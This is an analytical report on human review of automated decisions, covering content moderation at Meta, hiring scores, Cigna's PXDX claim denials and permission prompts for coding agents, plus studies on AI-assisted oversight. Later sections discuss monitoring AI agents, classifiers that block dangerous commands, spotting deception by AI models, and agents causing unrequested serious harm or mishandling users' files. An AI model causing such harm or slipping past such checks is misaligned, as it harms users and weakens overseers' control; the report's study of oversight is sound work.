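A second opinion that is always shown, and that makes reviewers confirm fewer flags whether right or wrong, has the opposite effect on accuracy to a persuasive explanation. It is therefore best used on queues where many flags are wrong, or for penalties where a wrongful decision does the most harm. Showing it only on request avoids some of the loss of accuracy, but a reviewer who hasn't noticed a problem has no reason to ask. In the experiment by Mohammadi and Yasseri, note writers were also less likely to engage with counterarguments. Neither study tested second opinions on flags. A second model trained on the same past decisions may also fail to raise the objection the reviewer needs.

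### The user's own account

An appeal reviewer who reads the user's explanation has evidence that the first reviewer lacked. Meta began letting users explain their posts when they appeal on Facebook in August 2023 and on Instagram that November, according to its *Adding Context to User Appeals* (2025). The Oversight Board's *2023 Annual Report Shows Board's Impact on Meta* (2024) reports that one in three users who gave a reason in February 2024 said the post was a joke, while others said they were raising awareness. Neither source gives the number of decisions that these explanations changed, so the evidence shows that users want to explain themselves but not that reviewers take their explanations into account.

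*AppealMod* is better evidence because it was a four-month randomised trial in a real community, r/pics, with more than 29 million members. Banned users in one group had to answer questions about their behaviour and the forum's rules before a moderator saw their appeal. About 70% of them gave up, including 91.3% of those who had written abusive appeals. Moderators read 30% of the appeals in this group but granted roughly as many as in the other group, so an appeal that reached them was about three times as likely to succeed.

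The equal totals suggest that few deserving users gave up, but the form may have discouraged some while the extra information helped others win their appeals. The risk of discouraging deserving users is greater on a platform where many people write in a second language, and the Digital Services Act calls for complaint systems to be easily accessible. A short optional box, like Meta's, carries less of that risk but also saves moderators less work.

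### Reducing what moderators have to see

Earlier experiments, reviewed in *HateBuffer* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2025), found that blurring images or showing them in greyscale improved how people felt without making people less accurate. Text is harder to soften because its meaning causes the harm. The HateBuffer tool hides the target of an insult and rewrites offensive phrases more mildly, and its full version lets moderators click to see the originals.

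Park and colleagues tested it on 80 people in South Korea, 11 of whom had moderation experience, giving each person 100 news comments. Participants who used it rated the hateful comments as less severe, and many said it protected them. Their mood and fatigue afterwards were no better than the control group's. Accuracy ranged from 75% to 80% across the groups, with no significant difference.

The study had 20 people in each group, however, so it could have missed a real loss. People who saw comments with the target hidden found 54% of the hateful ones, compared with 62% in the control group and 71% with the full version. The hate-speech rule depends on whom a comment attacks, so it seems unwise to hide the target without giving reviewers a way to reveal it. The full version took about 25 minutes for the 100 comments, compared with 18. Under a fixed quota, a moderator who used that protection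 would get a lower score, as some already do when they blur images.

### The price of six seconds

In the earlier example of 7,385 flags, of which 4,985 are false, reviewing every flag once at 20 seconds each takes 41 hours. At the $20 an hour that Tonneau and colleagues assume, that costs about $820.

| Change | Extra time for the 7,385 flags | Strongest evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Marked words in the post | Saves 2.7 hours | Working moderators, for speed |
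| *HateBuffer*, full version | 8.7 hours | Laboratory, few moderators |
| Blind first judgment, with one unflagged post for every four flagged | 10.3 hours | Laboratory, other tasks |
| Reading a 40-word AI argument against each flag | 20.5 hours | Laboratory, other tasks |
| Six more seconds for every flag | 12.3 hours | Recommended, with laboratory evidence on hurrying |
| A second, two-minute review of the 5% most severe cases | 12.3 hours | Recommended, with simulations on laboratory data |

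Giving every case six more seconds of review costs about $246, the same as giving one case in twenty a two-minute second review. The six extra seconds would spare about 105 lawful posts, only about five of them among the severe cases. This estimate assumes, as before, that a hurried reviewer rejects 50% of false flags, that two minutes would raise this to 85%, and that the gain grows evenly with time.

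If severe flags are false as often as the rest, the 369 severe cases include 249 false flags, and the hurried reviewer confirms 125 of them. An independent second reviewer with two minutes would reject 106 of those. Spending the same money on the extra seconds would prevent about as many mistakes, but the second reviewer prevents the ones that would have led to someone losing an account. The second reviewer would also wrongly clear about 11 real violations that the first had confirmed, so a platform might prefer the extra seconds for credible threats.

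If the platform sends the second reviewer all 369 cases, she can judge each one without knowing the first verdict. Sending her only the 233 that her colleague confirmed would cut her work by more than a third and save about $90, but she would know the first verdict before she opened each post.

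## Does every flag need a person if the machine makes fewer mistakes?

Giving reviewers more time, marking words for them and adding second reviewers can help only if a person looks at the flag. Meta increasingly doubts that a person should. In November 2026 the company said that its newer AI systems make 13% fewer mistakes than people on average and find 10% more violations. If so, requiring a person to confirm every flag could make moderation less accurate, and would expose people to violent and sexual images for little benefit. Some critics dispute the figures. Others would keep a person in certain decisions even if people were wrong slightly more often than the software.

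### What Meta has measured

Meta's most impressive figure covers only adult sexual solicitation. When it announced the new systems in March, Meta said that in early tests they had caught twice as much of this content as its review teams, with over 60% fewer mistakes. It said they had also found 5,000 scam attempts a day that no review team had caught, and had detected one stolen account from a login in a new place, a changed password and profile edits, each of which would look harmless to a reviewer on its own. These gains are plausible because scams and solicitation follow patterns that recur across many accounts, and software can compare far more accounts than a person can.

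If the systems make 60% fewer mistakes than people on solicitation but only 13% fewer on average, the reduction must be smaller than 13% on some other content, and the systems may make more mistakes than people on some of it. The two figures come from tests months apart, so the software may have changed between them.

Meta doesn't define "mistake." Suppose a set of posts contains 100 violations, and reviewers find 80 of them and wrongly remove eight lawful posts. About 91% of their removals are correct, the same precision that Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) gives for all enforcement on Facebook. A system that finds 10% more violations finds 88 and misses 12. If only wrongful removals count as mistakes, 13% fewer mistakes means the system wrongly removes about seven lawful posts instead of eight. If missed violations also count, the reviewers made 28 mistakes and the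 system made about 24. Twelve of the system's mistakes are then wrongful removals, 50% more than the reviewers made. The first reading is more natural because Meta lists the additional violations separately, but its statement allows both.

The average could also hide the errors outside English that Meta's employees complained about. If 90 of every 100 reviewer mistakes are in widely spoken languages, software that makes 20% fewer mistakes in those languages and 50% more in the rest would make 87 in total, 13% fewer than the reviewers. Meta says the new systems work in languages spoken by 98% of people online, up from about 80 languages before, but that doesn't show how accurate they are in each language. Where Meta has no reviewers who know a language, it can't compare the software with them. A test also needs reliable labels, and York and McSherry cite a 2025 report by the Center for Democracy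 and Technology that found inconsistent and inaccurate labels in datasets for Maghrebi Arabic and Kiswahili, partly because companies had hired few annotators who spoke them.

Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) says the company compares each system's decisions with those of its most experienced reviewers, and deploys a system only after it has consistently outperformed current methods. Meta doesn't describe the posts in the test, the accuracy a system must reach or who decides the right answers. If experienced reviewers do so by following the internal manual, the manual's errors count as right answers. The test may also favour the software, because models trained on reviewers' past decisions may have learned to imitate the judgments Meta grades them against.

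Meta is also changing how it measures what its systems miss. It estimates the prevalence of violations by labelling samples of what people see, and it announced in March that its next reports would use AI for the labelling. Changes in labelling can change the estimate. On Instagram, the measured prevalence of nudity rose in late 2025, and Meta attributed the rise to better reviewer training and workflows. If the AI that labels the samples overlooks the same coded insults as the AI that moderates, the statistics will omit insults that are still on the platform.

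The Oversight Board had asked Meta to publish its test results, and by October it had early, confidential access to the new enforcement system, according to its *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation* (2026). The Board may be able to check some of Meta's claims, but nobody else can judge those checks until it publishes them. An independent check matters because Meta has a lot of money at stake. The change should save it billions a year, according to a Financial Times report cited in The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast*. Meta disputes that cost is the reason and cites quality instead.

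Even if Meta's average is right, the software still makes 87 mistakes for every 100 that reviewers made, and a person who checks its decisions might catch some of them. Whether she improves overall accuracy depends on how many correct flags she also rejects. If 91% of flags are right, the reviewer from the first example would be slightly less accurate than one who approves every flag. She would still be worth having for anyone who thinks a wrongful removal is more than about 1.2 times as bad as a missed violation.

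### The case for checking samples

Confirming flags can harm reviewers more than it helps users. If 99% of flags on gruesome images are right and a reviewer catches 85% of the wrong ones, she has to view about 118 images for each lawful post she saves. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, which is generally wary of automated moderation, says its main benefit is sparing people this work. It adds that the people who label training data for the models face similar material, so automation shifts some of the harm to them.

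Griffin and Stallman read the Digital Services Act as allowing platforms to answer complaints without a person examining each one, and they think this is also good policy. They argue in Verfassungsblog that giving overworked moderators more cases will mostly produce more rubber-stamping. They would rather have a smaller, better trained and better paid staff examine statistically representative samples and use the findings to correct the software. If the software confuses news about terrorism with recruitment, an expert can identify the features that separate the two. If it matches posts against a faulty list, the expert can look for the flaw in how entries are added.

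This requires experts who understand what triggers a flag and software that improves in response to their corrections. Griffin and Stallman call this combination "bilateral explainability". A moderator who only presses "remove" or "keep" gives the engineers much less information. If an expert explains that the classifier reacted to a slur and ignored the question after it, the engineers know which kind of post to collect.

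Sampling has to produce such corrections to be worth the money. In the earlier example, hurried reviewers spent 41 hours on 7,385 flags and, if they rejected half of the false ones, spared about 2,500 lawful posts. In the same time, experts could spend ten minutes on each of 246 flags. About 166 of these would be false, so the experts could directly save at most that many posts. To do as much good as the hurried reviewers, they would also need to find changes that prevented nearly half of the remaining false flags. That is a lot to expect from one round of sampling, but a successful change would keep protecting users in later batches of a million posts, while the reviewers would need another 41 hours for each batch.

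Griffin and Stallman don't measure how much such corrections improve a moderation system. Their argument is strongest where the software often makes the same mistake. The change to Instagram's software after the Oversight Board's breast cancer case is a small example.

### Rare posts and sudden failures

Random samples often miss rare mistakes. If the software misreads a new political slogan in one flag out of 5,000, a random sample of 400 flags has about an 8% chance of containing at least one example. A moderator who knows the country might recognise the slogan the first time she saw it, if she had time to read the post.

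Critics worry most about such mistakes when they affect political posts. Monitoring groups reported surges of restrictions on Facebook and Instagram accounts during important political events in Brazil, Turkey, the United States and the EU, according to *Meta insiders warn AI moderation push risks sweeping political consequences*. A surge doesn't show that the restrictions were wrong, because rule-breaking may also rise around an election. But if a post is wrongly removed in the last week of a campaign, restoring it the next month can't repair the harm. Griffin and Stallman propose that experts move people and computing power towards such events as they happen. A platform can also sample more heavily from a particular country or topic, which makes rare errors there much easier to find.

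Coded language is harder to check by sampling flags. CyberWell (2026), an organisation that campaigns against online antisemitism, told the Oversight Board about an AI-made Instagram video in which Hitler dances in front of Auschwitz. The text over it refers to six million and includes a juice box emoji, which some users write in place of "Jews" because the words sound alike. Meta says its new systems understand regional code words and emoji meanings. An outside tester could test this claim by collecting such posts and counting how many the software finds. CyberWell's example supports hiring people who know the codes, but not to confirm flags, since posts like this may never be flagged.

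Software can also fail everywhere at once. In the last quarter of 2025, a bug more than doubled the number of Meta's false positives for what the company called "a very brief period". Tired moderators make somewhat different mistakes from one another, but a faulty update repeats the same mistake for everyone. Failures can also last for years in one language. York and McSherry cite leaked documents showing that Meta's software for detecting terrorist content wrongly deleted nonviolent Arabic posts 77% of the time. That software is much older than the systems Meta is now introducing, but the case shows that a good global average doesn't guarantee accurate moderation in Arabic.

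A human check on every flag would have limited the damage in both cases, if reviewers had noticed the mistakes. Daily samples would have revealed the problem quickly. If 9% of removals were wrongful and the number of wrongful removals then doubled while correct removals stayed the same, a sample of 400 removals would contain about 66 mistakes instead of 36, a rise far too large to be chance. But the software would already have removed a day's worth of lawful posts. A platform that relies on samples therefore also needs a way to restore every post that a faulty version removed, without waiting for each user to appeal.

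### Reasons that don't depend on accuracy

In *Humans in the Loop*, Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) complain that lawmakers often require a person in a decision without saying what that person should do. They list nine roles the person might have. Griffin and Stallman use a list of six, which leaves out the resilience, stand-in and friction roles. The table applies all nine to moderation.

| Role | What the person does in moderation | Does a more accurate machine weaken the case for her? |
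|---|---|---|
| Corrective | Rejects false flags | Yes |
| Justificatory | Gives the user reasons for the decision | Only if accurate software also explains itself well |
| Dignitary | Hears a user who has lost a post or account | No |
| Accountability | Answers for the decision | No |
| Interface | Helps the user deal with the system | Only if software can give the same help |
| Warm body | Keeps a job that software could do | No |
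| Resilience | Stops the software when it fails | Partly, because failures become rarer |
| Stand-in | Shows that somebody took part | No |
| Friction | Slows the machine down | Partly, because there are fewer mistakes to delay |

The numerical evidence that human reviewers correct errors is strongest when the machine is inaccurate. Crootof and colleagues describe a Michigan system that accused people of unemployment fraud and began to take money from their wages and tax refunds. An audit later found that 93% of the accusations made without human involvement were wrong, compared with 44% of those a person had reviewed. Review may have prevented many false accusations, although the reviewed cases may also have been different from the start, and it still let many through.

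Rubber-stamping fully serves only the stand-in role. If a law or a company only wants to show that somebody took part, a reviewer who confirms every flag does that as well as a careful one. Crootof and colleagues list both distasteful and admirable reasons for involving a person, so they aren't recommending that anyone hire people for this role.

Griffin and Stallman dismiss the idea that human review protects users' dignity in ordinary moderation. They see no dignity in letting any user demand that a poorly paid worker far away "quickly glances at their content". Their argument is persuasive against a quick glance, but less so against a slower review that lets a user explain herself to somebody able to change the result. It would also be odd to settle the question by pointing to moderators' bad conditions, since the platform could improve them.

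Software may be able to do some of the explaining. Meta announced an AI support assistant on the same day as its new moderation systems. It helps users see why a post was removed and what they can do about it, and typically answers in under five seconds. The company says most people who gave feedback had a positive experience. But they may differ from those who didn't, and satisfaction with help resetting a password is weak evidence of how well the assistant serves people who lose an account. Harrison Dupré reports that even some Meta employees say it has become much harder to reach anyone who can help with a complicated case. When a decision is wrong, a clear explanation from the assistant justifies it to the user without anyone having reconsidered it.

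### Blame without control

A user might also want a person involved so that somebody answers for a mistake. Elish (2019) warns in *Moral Crumple Zones* that this can put the blame on the wrong person. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, the nearest human operator absorbs the blame for a failure she had little control over, which protects the technology's reputation.

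One of her examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Operators shut off pumps that were cooling the reactor, and a newspaper headline blamed the accident primarily on human error. But the control room had no direct indicator of the reactor's water level, so the operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. Managers had also ignored a filter that kept causing problems. Elish agrees that the operators made the accident worse, but she objects that the press and, in part, the official inquiry treated their actions separately from the conditions other people had created.

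A moderator who had 20 seconds and saw only one image out of eight is in a similar position. The log contains her decision, but someone else chose the threshold, the quota and what appeared on her screen. Unlike with nuclear operators, the public almost never learns moderators' names, so critics usually blame the platform. Inside the company, though, the moderator gets a lower accuracy score or loses a bonus. The company can also call a wrongful removal a reviewer's mistake, which may be true and still hide why the mistake was likely.

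Elish studied a few famous accidents and how people reported them, so her work can't show how often this happens in moderation. But it weakens the accountability argument for confirming every flag. Whatever the log records, the person who approved the classifier and set its threshold is in a better position to answer for the decision than a reviewer who had no control over it. Griffin and Stallman also consider the reviewer's role in accountability less relevant because the Digital Services Act already makes platforms answer to regulators for their moderation.

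### People for the gravest cases

Many people in this dispute accept that humans should handle the most serious or uncertain cases and software the rest, but they disagree about where to divide the work. Meta would keep human reviewers for appeals against account bans and for police reports. Griffin and Stallman also want fuller review of bans. They would let the user communicate with the reviewer and, if a machine's mistake led to the ban, have the reviewer correct the training examples behind the mistake.

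Careful review of bans looks affordable. Spending ten minutes on each of the 3.8 million complaints that EU users made about closed Facebook accounts in the first half of 2025 would take about 600 full-time reviewers, roughly a tenth of Meta's moderators for the EU. Many of those complaints probably come from people who run fake accounts, so Meta could spend less time on them.

Reports of child abuse vary more. Facebook, Instagram and Threads sent over 2.6 million to the American clearing house NCMEC in the last quarter of 2025, and more than two million concerned shared or re-shared images and videos. Reports about exact copies of known images need little judgment. Another 660,000 involved inappropriate interactions with children, and conversations can be misread. At ten minutes each, reviewing those reports would take about 210 people. Meta hasn't said whether its promise to keep people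 involved in police reports covers every report to NCMEC.

Contested context is the hardest category to define, because software that misses the context of a post won't recognise that the post needs a person. A platform can partly solve this with rules that don't depend on the software's understanding. It could have a person review every removal of a news outlet's post, every flag on a listed slur where the user appeals with an explanation, and every flag in a language where recent samples showed poor accuracy. The second rule would get the shopkeeper a human review, but only after the software had removed her photograph.

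The 41 hours from the earlier example would pay for two-minute reviews of the 369 most severe cases, a sample of 400 flags and about 460 contested cases. That leaves about 6,150 flags that nobody looks at. Whether this is acceptable depends on how good the flags are:

| Share of flags that are right | Lawful posts removed if nobody looks | Lawful posts a hurried reviewer would save | Violations she would wrongly put back |
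|---|---|---|---|
| 32.5% | 4,150 | 2,075 | 200 |
| 91% | 550 | 275 | 560 |

The table again assumes that a hurried reviewer rejects half of the false flags and a tenth of the correct ones. Ending human review of ordinary flags would be reckless on the first queue. On the second, she restores about two violating posts for every lawful one.

York and McSherry want more human review than Meta does. They recommend that automated tools help moderators instead of replacing them, and that human moderators promptly decide all appeals. But they also endorse the Santa Clara Principles, moderation standards developed through wide international consultation, which allow automated removal, with or without human review, when there is "sufficiently high confidence" in its accuracy. These positions are consistent if York and McSherry mean that software may make the first decision but people must decide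 every appeal. They also ask lawmakers not to require automated moderation.

The Oversight Board hasn't chosen between human and automated moderation. Its co-chairs wrote in March that both need independent, transparent oversight. In October, the Board opened a consultation on how language models compare with older classifiers and human reviewers, how systems should route cases to people, and how to test and audit the models. It plans to publish guidance for the whole industry.

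Moderators' unions have helped gather evidence that supports giving moderators more time and better protection, which a platform could do with a small staff or a large one. For the moderators, the choice is between a better job and no job. Griffin and Stallman call preserving these jobs a very bad reason for human review, because the work is so unpleasant. A moderator with few other options might reasonably answer that the work should improve before anyone abolishes it. Heer (2026), in *Meta Insiders Concerned Over A.I. Content Moderation Push*, thinks Meta can't win either way, but attributes this to its own decision to build such large platforms.

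### What better data could settle

Several of these disputes are about facts. If Meta published its mistakes by rule and language, with the number of posts tested and the time its reviewers had, outsiders could see whether the software does worse in Kiswahili than in English. Blind tests could show how many of the software's remaining mistakes a reviewer catches. A platform could also have experts review a sample of flags in half its queues, have hurried reviewers confirm flags in the other half, and compare wrongful removals after six months.

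Other disagreements would remain even with perfect data. Suppose everyone accepted that software wrongly rejects 50 of every 1,000 appeals against account bans and that people wrongly reject 60. Someone who thinks banned users are owed a human hearing might accept the ten extra mistakes. Someone who cares only about the result would not, and neither would most of the ten users whose appeals were wrongly rejected. If the gap were 200 mistakes, few people would still insist on the hearing. How much accuracy to give up for a hearing is a question of values, and so is how much distress moderators should bear to save one lawful post.

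A platform can sometimes avoid choosing between people and software by applying Berger and colleagues' rule, in which a second person decides only when the first disagrees with the software. A person would consider every banned user's case, and disagreements with the software could still reveal some of the reviewers' mistakes. This would cost more than using software alone, so it makes sense for account bans but probably not for deleted comments.

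## What does moderation show about human oversight of AI decisions at scale?

Recruiters, insurance doctors and programmers also approve machine outputs in bulk. Comparing them with moderators helps show which problems come from moderation's quotas and contracts and which appear wherever people approve machine outputs many times a day.

### Job applicants with low scores

Between March 2025 and January 2026 the ICO, the British data protection regulator, looked at how employers use software to choose between job applicants. It dealt with more than 30 employers, according to the law firm A&O Shearman. The main finding of the ICO's *Recruitment rewired*, published on 31 March 2026, was that many employers are "likely relying on solely automated decisions", as quoted by another law firm, Keystone Law (2026).

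The tools score how well each applicant fits the job from written answers or skills tests, using weights that the recruiter sets. Managers see the scores on a dashboard and pick who goes forward. The manager who only glanced at the red candidates was probably not unusual, since the ICO often saw evidence that managers were unlikely to look at low-scoring applicants' scores or answers. Employers also couldn't consistently show how they kept managers from relying too heavily on the scores when many people applied. A strong applicant with a low score would probably have been rejected too, so these decisions fail the counterfactual test.

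Nobody knows how often the scores are wrong, because an employer rarely finds out how a rejected applicant would have done the job. The employer also has little reason to find out, since it needs only one good person. If 500 people apply and a manager spends five minutes on each application, reading them all takes about 42 hours, while reading only the 50 that the software ranks highly takes about four. A platform also loses very little when it wrongly removes a post, but the author can at least see that the post is gone.

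The ICO cites a survey by Zinc, a background-checking company, in which 37% of 1,000 British recruitment and personnel staff automated rejections entirely. The law blog Technology's Legal Edge (2026) predicts that many employers will accept that their decisions are automated and apply the legal safeguards, because genuine review of every applicant will often be impractical at high volumes. British law now allows this, and it is more honest than having a person glance at a low score. But applicants then have to find the mistakes, as users do when platforms review decisions only on appeal.

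### Insurance claims denied in batches

In March 2023 ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported on a system called PXDX at Cigna, one of the largest American health insurers. The software compares the test or treatment on a claim with the patient's diagnosis and flags combinations that aren't on an approved list. A company doctor then signs the denial. Over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way, at an average of 1.2 seconds each. At two minutes per claim, the work would have taken 10,000 hours instead of about 100. One former Cigna doctor said it took ten seconds to deny 50 claims at a time.

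Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said the system was meant to speed up payment for routine screenings, and that it was incorrect to say doctors could reject claims without examining them. In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025) for a lawsuit by patients, the company says that the 1.2-second figure is inaccurate and that its doctors could review the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information before approving a denial. In its formal answer to the lawsuit, Cigna (2025) also denies that PXDX is an "algorithm".

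Cigna's system differs from exact matching of known illegal images because two patients with the same diagnosis code may need different care, while exact copies of an image are all the same. Cigna could argue that the two are similar, since somebody decided in advance which diagnoses justify a test and comparing two codes takes a second or two. Nick van Terheyden's doctor suspected a vitamin D deficiency, and a $350 blood test confirmed it. Cigna refused to pay for the test, saying it was not "medically necessary". On appeal, a second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because the records showed no earlier deficiency. An outside doctor then read van Terheyden's medical record and found the test justified, and Cigna eventually paid.

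The first doctor was in much the same position as the reviewers who saw one image of the Argentine poem. Former employees said that doctors using PXDX saw no patient records, so a doctor could not have caught this kind of mistake even with more time. One case can't show how many of the 300,000 denials were wrong, and appeals would show little more, since Cigna expected only 5% of people to appeal.

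Cigna also had a stronger financial reason to confirm flags than most platforms have. Processing a denial in the ordinary way could cost a few hundred dollars, so Cigna had paid many small claims. Once doctors could sign denials in batches, denying these claims became cheaper than paying them. When Cigna considered adding one nerve test to the list, it expected to deny 17,800 more claims a year and save about $2.4 million, or $135 a claim. Cigna used dashboards that allowed its doctors four minutes for each request that needed approval in advance, according to an article reposted by PNHP, an American doctors' group. That is 200 times as long as the PXDX average, and some of the doctors still complained that it was too short to do a good job.

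The patients' lawsuit, in a federal court in California, has not yet resolved whether the doctors' review was real. In March 2025 the judge dismissed the main claim for unpaid benefits and half of the original plaintiffs. He let other plaintiffs argue that Cigna had breached its duty to plan members and California's law on unfair competition. By August 2026 two named plaintiffs remained and Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages, according to the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026). The two sides proposed March 2027 for finishing their written arguments on whether the case can proceed as a class action. A similar case is under way in Connecticut.

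### Permission prompts from coding agents

Coding agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex write software and run commands on the user's computer. In their more cautious settings, they stop to ask permission before certain actions. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes 10,000 typical actions by Codex inside OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed within a restricted area where the agent needs no permission. The other 720 would each have interrupted a user, but OpenAI had a second AI agent review them instead, and it approved 713 and denied seven.

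Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users accept 97% of permission prompts. The company thinks this suggests that many click without reading, but the figure alone is weak evidence of that, for the same reason a moderator's agreement rate is. Judged by approval rate, Claude Code's users would be stricter than OpenAI's reviewing agent, which approved 99% of its requests.

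Anthropic also hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it, while an automated classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers rejected about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. That decline is the best evidence here of what long shifts might do to moderators.

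If one prompt in a hundred is dangerous and users catch 13.6% of those, nearly all of the 3% of prompts they reject must be for harmless commands. That is plausible, because users also reject actions for reasons other than danger. In a survey of 203 developers in Wu, Wermke and colleagues' (2026) *From Delegation to Action Approval*, 65% said they stepped in when an agent misunderstood the task, and 34% when it was about to run a risky command.

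The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than ordinary users and may have been less careful. Anthropic also had a commercial reason to show that people review badly, since it was making the classifier the default. It doesn't report how many safe commands the classifier would have blocked in the same test. But these problems would have to account for a gap of 75 percentage points. The programmer and blogger Simon Willison agrees that the classifier is better than constant prompts, but notes that it would still have let 11% of the dangerous commands through.

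Anthropic's figures from real use are weaker evidence, because a model graded the harm and people who choose manual approval may be doing riskier work. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm the user hadn't asked for, compared with 2.4% of those with the classifier.

The survey suggests that knowing about the danger doesn't make people check more. Of the developers who knew of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 43% of the others. Developers on safety-critical systems also reported approving more without close review for six of seven types of action. Even among developers who carefully read most or all of the code an agent wrote, 61% often approved some actions without close review. The answers are self-reported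 and the researchers did not seek a representative sample, but careful developers have no obvious reason to invent such habits.

Human review can fail partly because the prompt leaves out information users need. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of these, users had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the prompt showed the command but not what it would do to their files. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine regardless of what the script contains.

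By contrast, Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans that the agent proposes before it starts work. Plans describe in ordinary language what the agent intends to do, so users can compare them with what they want. Users may also be paying more attention when they review plans, and Anthropic's figures don't separate the two explanations.

### Where refusing costs more than approving

| Setting | Volume | How often the machine is wrong | What the reviewer can check | Cost of refusing |
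|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderation | About 1,500 items a shift in India | Almost never for known images, over 95% of the time in one ranking of hateful tweets | Usually the whole post, if the screen shows it | More clicks, and perhaps a lower score or bonus |
| Hiring | Up to hundreds of applicants for a job | Unknown | The applicant's answers, but not future work | Time spent reading low scorers |
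| Insurance (PXDX) | Over 300,000 denials in two months | Unknown | Codes and a coverage policy | The claim gets paid, and the doctor clears fewer cases on a monthly scorecard |
| Coding agents | 720 requests in 10,000 actions at OpenAI | About 1% of requests, by an AI reviewer's count | The command, but often not its effects | An interruption |

In all four settings, the reviewer does less work by agreeing with the machine. Developers approve commands without reading them, even though a destructive one can wipe out their own work. So although moderators, recruiters and insurance doctors confirm decisions that mainly hurt other people, making reviewers bear the consequences of their mistakes seems unlikely to fix moderation by itself.

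Unlike moderators, developers who approve a coding agent's actions have no quota and can take two minutes over any prompt. They still hurry, because the prompts interrupt them and nearly all are harmless. Moderators have a similar reason to hurry when 97% of the flags in their queue are right. If a platform ended its quotas, its reviewers might still speed up as its classifier improved.

### Does help from an AI make people better overseers?

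In AI safety, scalable oversight is the problem of supervising systems whose work people find hard to judge. One proposal is to give the human judge an AI assistant. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) tested this in *Human-AI Complementarity*, using 1,918 sentences written by Gemini models. Crowd workers and an AI fact-checker with web search separately judged whether each sentence was accurate. The fact-checker made up to 50 attempts per sentence, and its confidence was the share that gave the same answer.

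The AI judged 87.7% of the sentences correctly, compared with 75.1% for individual workers. On the 280 sentences where the AI was least confident, it was right 60.5% of the time and a majority vote of the workers was right 71.3% of the time. Using the workers' answers for those sentences and the AI's for the rest raised accuracy to 89.3%. A moderation queue with two thresholds divides the work in the same way. The method worked here because the AI's confidence predicted its mistakes well.

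Jain and colleagues then tried nine kinds of assistance on the doubtful sentences. When workers saw the AI's verdict along with its reasoning, they did better where the AI was right and worse where it was wrong. The best version showed only search results and quotations from web pages, with no verdict. Workers' accuracy rose from 71.3% to 79.3% where the AI was right and didn't fall where the AI was wrong. With this help, the combined accuracy of people and AI reached 91.3%. For a moderator judging the shopkeeper's photo, the equivalent would be a screen that shows the whole caption and her earlier posts about the shutter, without the score of 0.8.

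The gain disappeared in a later round, by which time workers had become much better at the task on their own and the quotations no longer helped. Showing them the verdict, reasoning and confidence made them do worse than they did with no help. Some of the 91.3% may also have come from practice, since workers from earlier rounds could take part again. Practised workers without help later brought the combined accuracy to 90.3%. Professional moderators are practised too, so they may gain less from such a display than new recruits. The workers also spent minutes on each sentence, and a moderator with 20 seconds could not read several quotations.

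A larger study was less encouraging. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, collected 35,613 judgments from 416 people on 3,957 items. The tasks included spotting deception by AI models and unsafe plans by AI agents. Groups of three people were right 62.5% of the time without help, and Anthropic's Sonnet model was right 65.3% of the time. People were right and Sonnet wrong on 12.7% of the items, so someone who always knew which of the two to trust would have been right 78.0% of the time.

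AI assistance left people with fewer chances to correct the models. In one version, people saw Sonnet's three best answers in random order, each with a short reason. The groups' accuracy on the items Sonnet got wrong fell from 36.7% to 20.6%, which cut the share of all items on which people could correct the model from 12.7% to about 7%. In the other version, Google's Gemini model split the task into smaller questions, and accuracy on the items Gemini got wrong fell from 36.2% to 21.8%. Overall accuracy barely changed, because people did better on the items the models got right.

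Shi and colleagues also tested 260 ways of choosing between the person's answer and the model's. Even the best choice rule for each was, on average, 0.3 percentage points worse than relying on whichever source was better. Google DeepMind's method had depended on a model whose confidence was a good guide to its mistakes, and the confidence of these models was a poorer guide. Models also do badly on the tasks tested, so the results may not apply to a classifier that is right 97% of the time.

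Without help, the groups recognised 89.7% of detailed unsafe plans as unsafe, a task that resembles approving an agent's actions. Anthropic's testers rejected 13.6% of dangerous commands. The comparison is loose because it sets groups of three judging plans against individuals judging commands. But the groups knew they were judging safety, while the testers were trying to get coding done. The testers probably missed dangerous commands more because they weren't paying attention than because they couldn't recognise them. A moderator who has spent an hour confirming good flags may likewise miss a bad one they could have recognised.

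Two other studies differ on how much assistance helps when the judge knows less than the AI. In *Confirmation bias* (2025), people judged answers in fields where they were unlikely to know anything the model didn't. Across two experiments, people with assistance did no better overall than a highly accurate model or people who simply consulted it. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), human judges corrected their judgments after hearing AI debates about ten scientific and technological discoveries, while AI judges weaker than the debaters did not. The human judges who began less confident gained more. Jain and colleagues had found no benefit from showing workers two opposing AI arguments, but those workers could check facts online, so the arguments may have helped less.

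### When the reviewer can't see the whole item

A moderator can usually take in everything relevant to a post if the platform shows it to her, but someone reviewing an AI agent's work often can't, even with unlimited access. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 69% of developers agreed that reading line by line can't keep up with the code agents write, and 58% found it very demanding to track changes across files, sessions or agents. Whether a change is safe may depend on code in another file, on what a command did an hour earlier, or on data the agent has already deleted.

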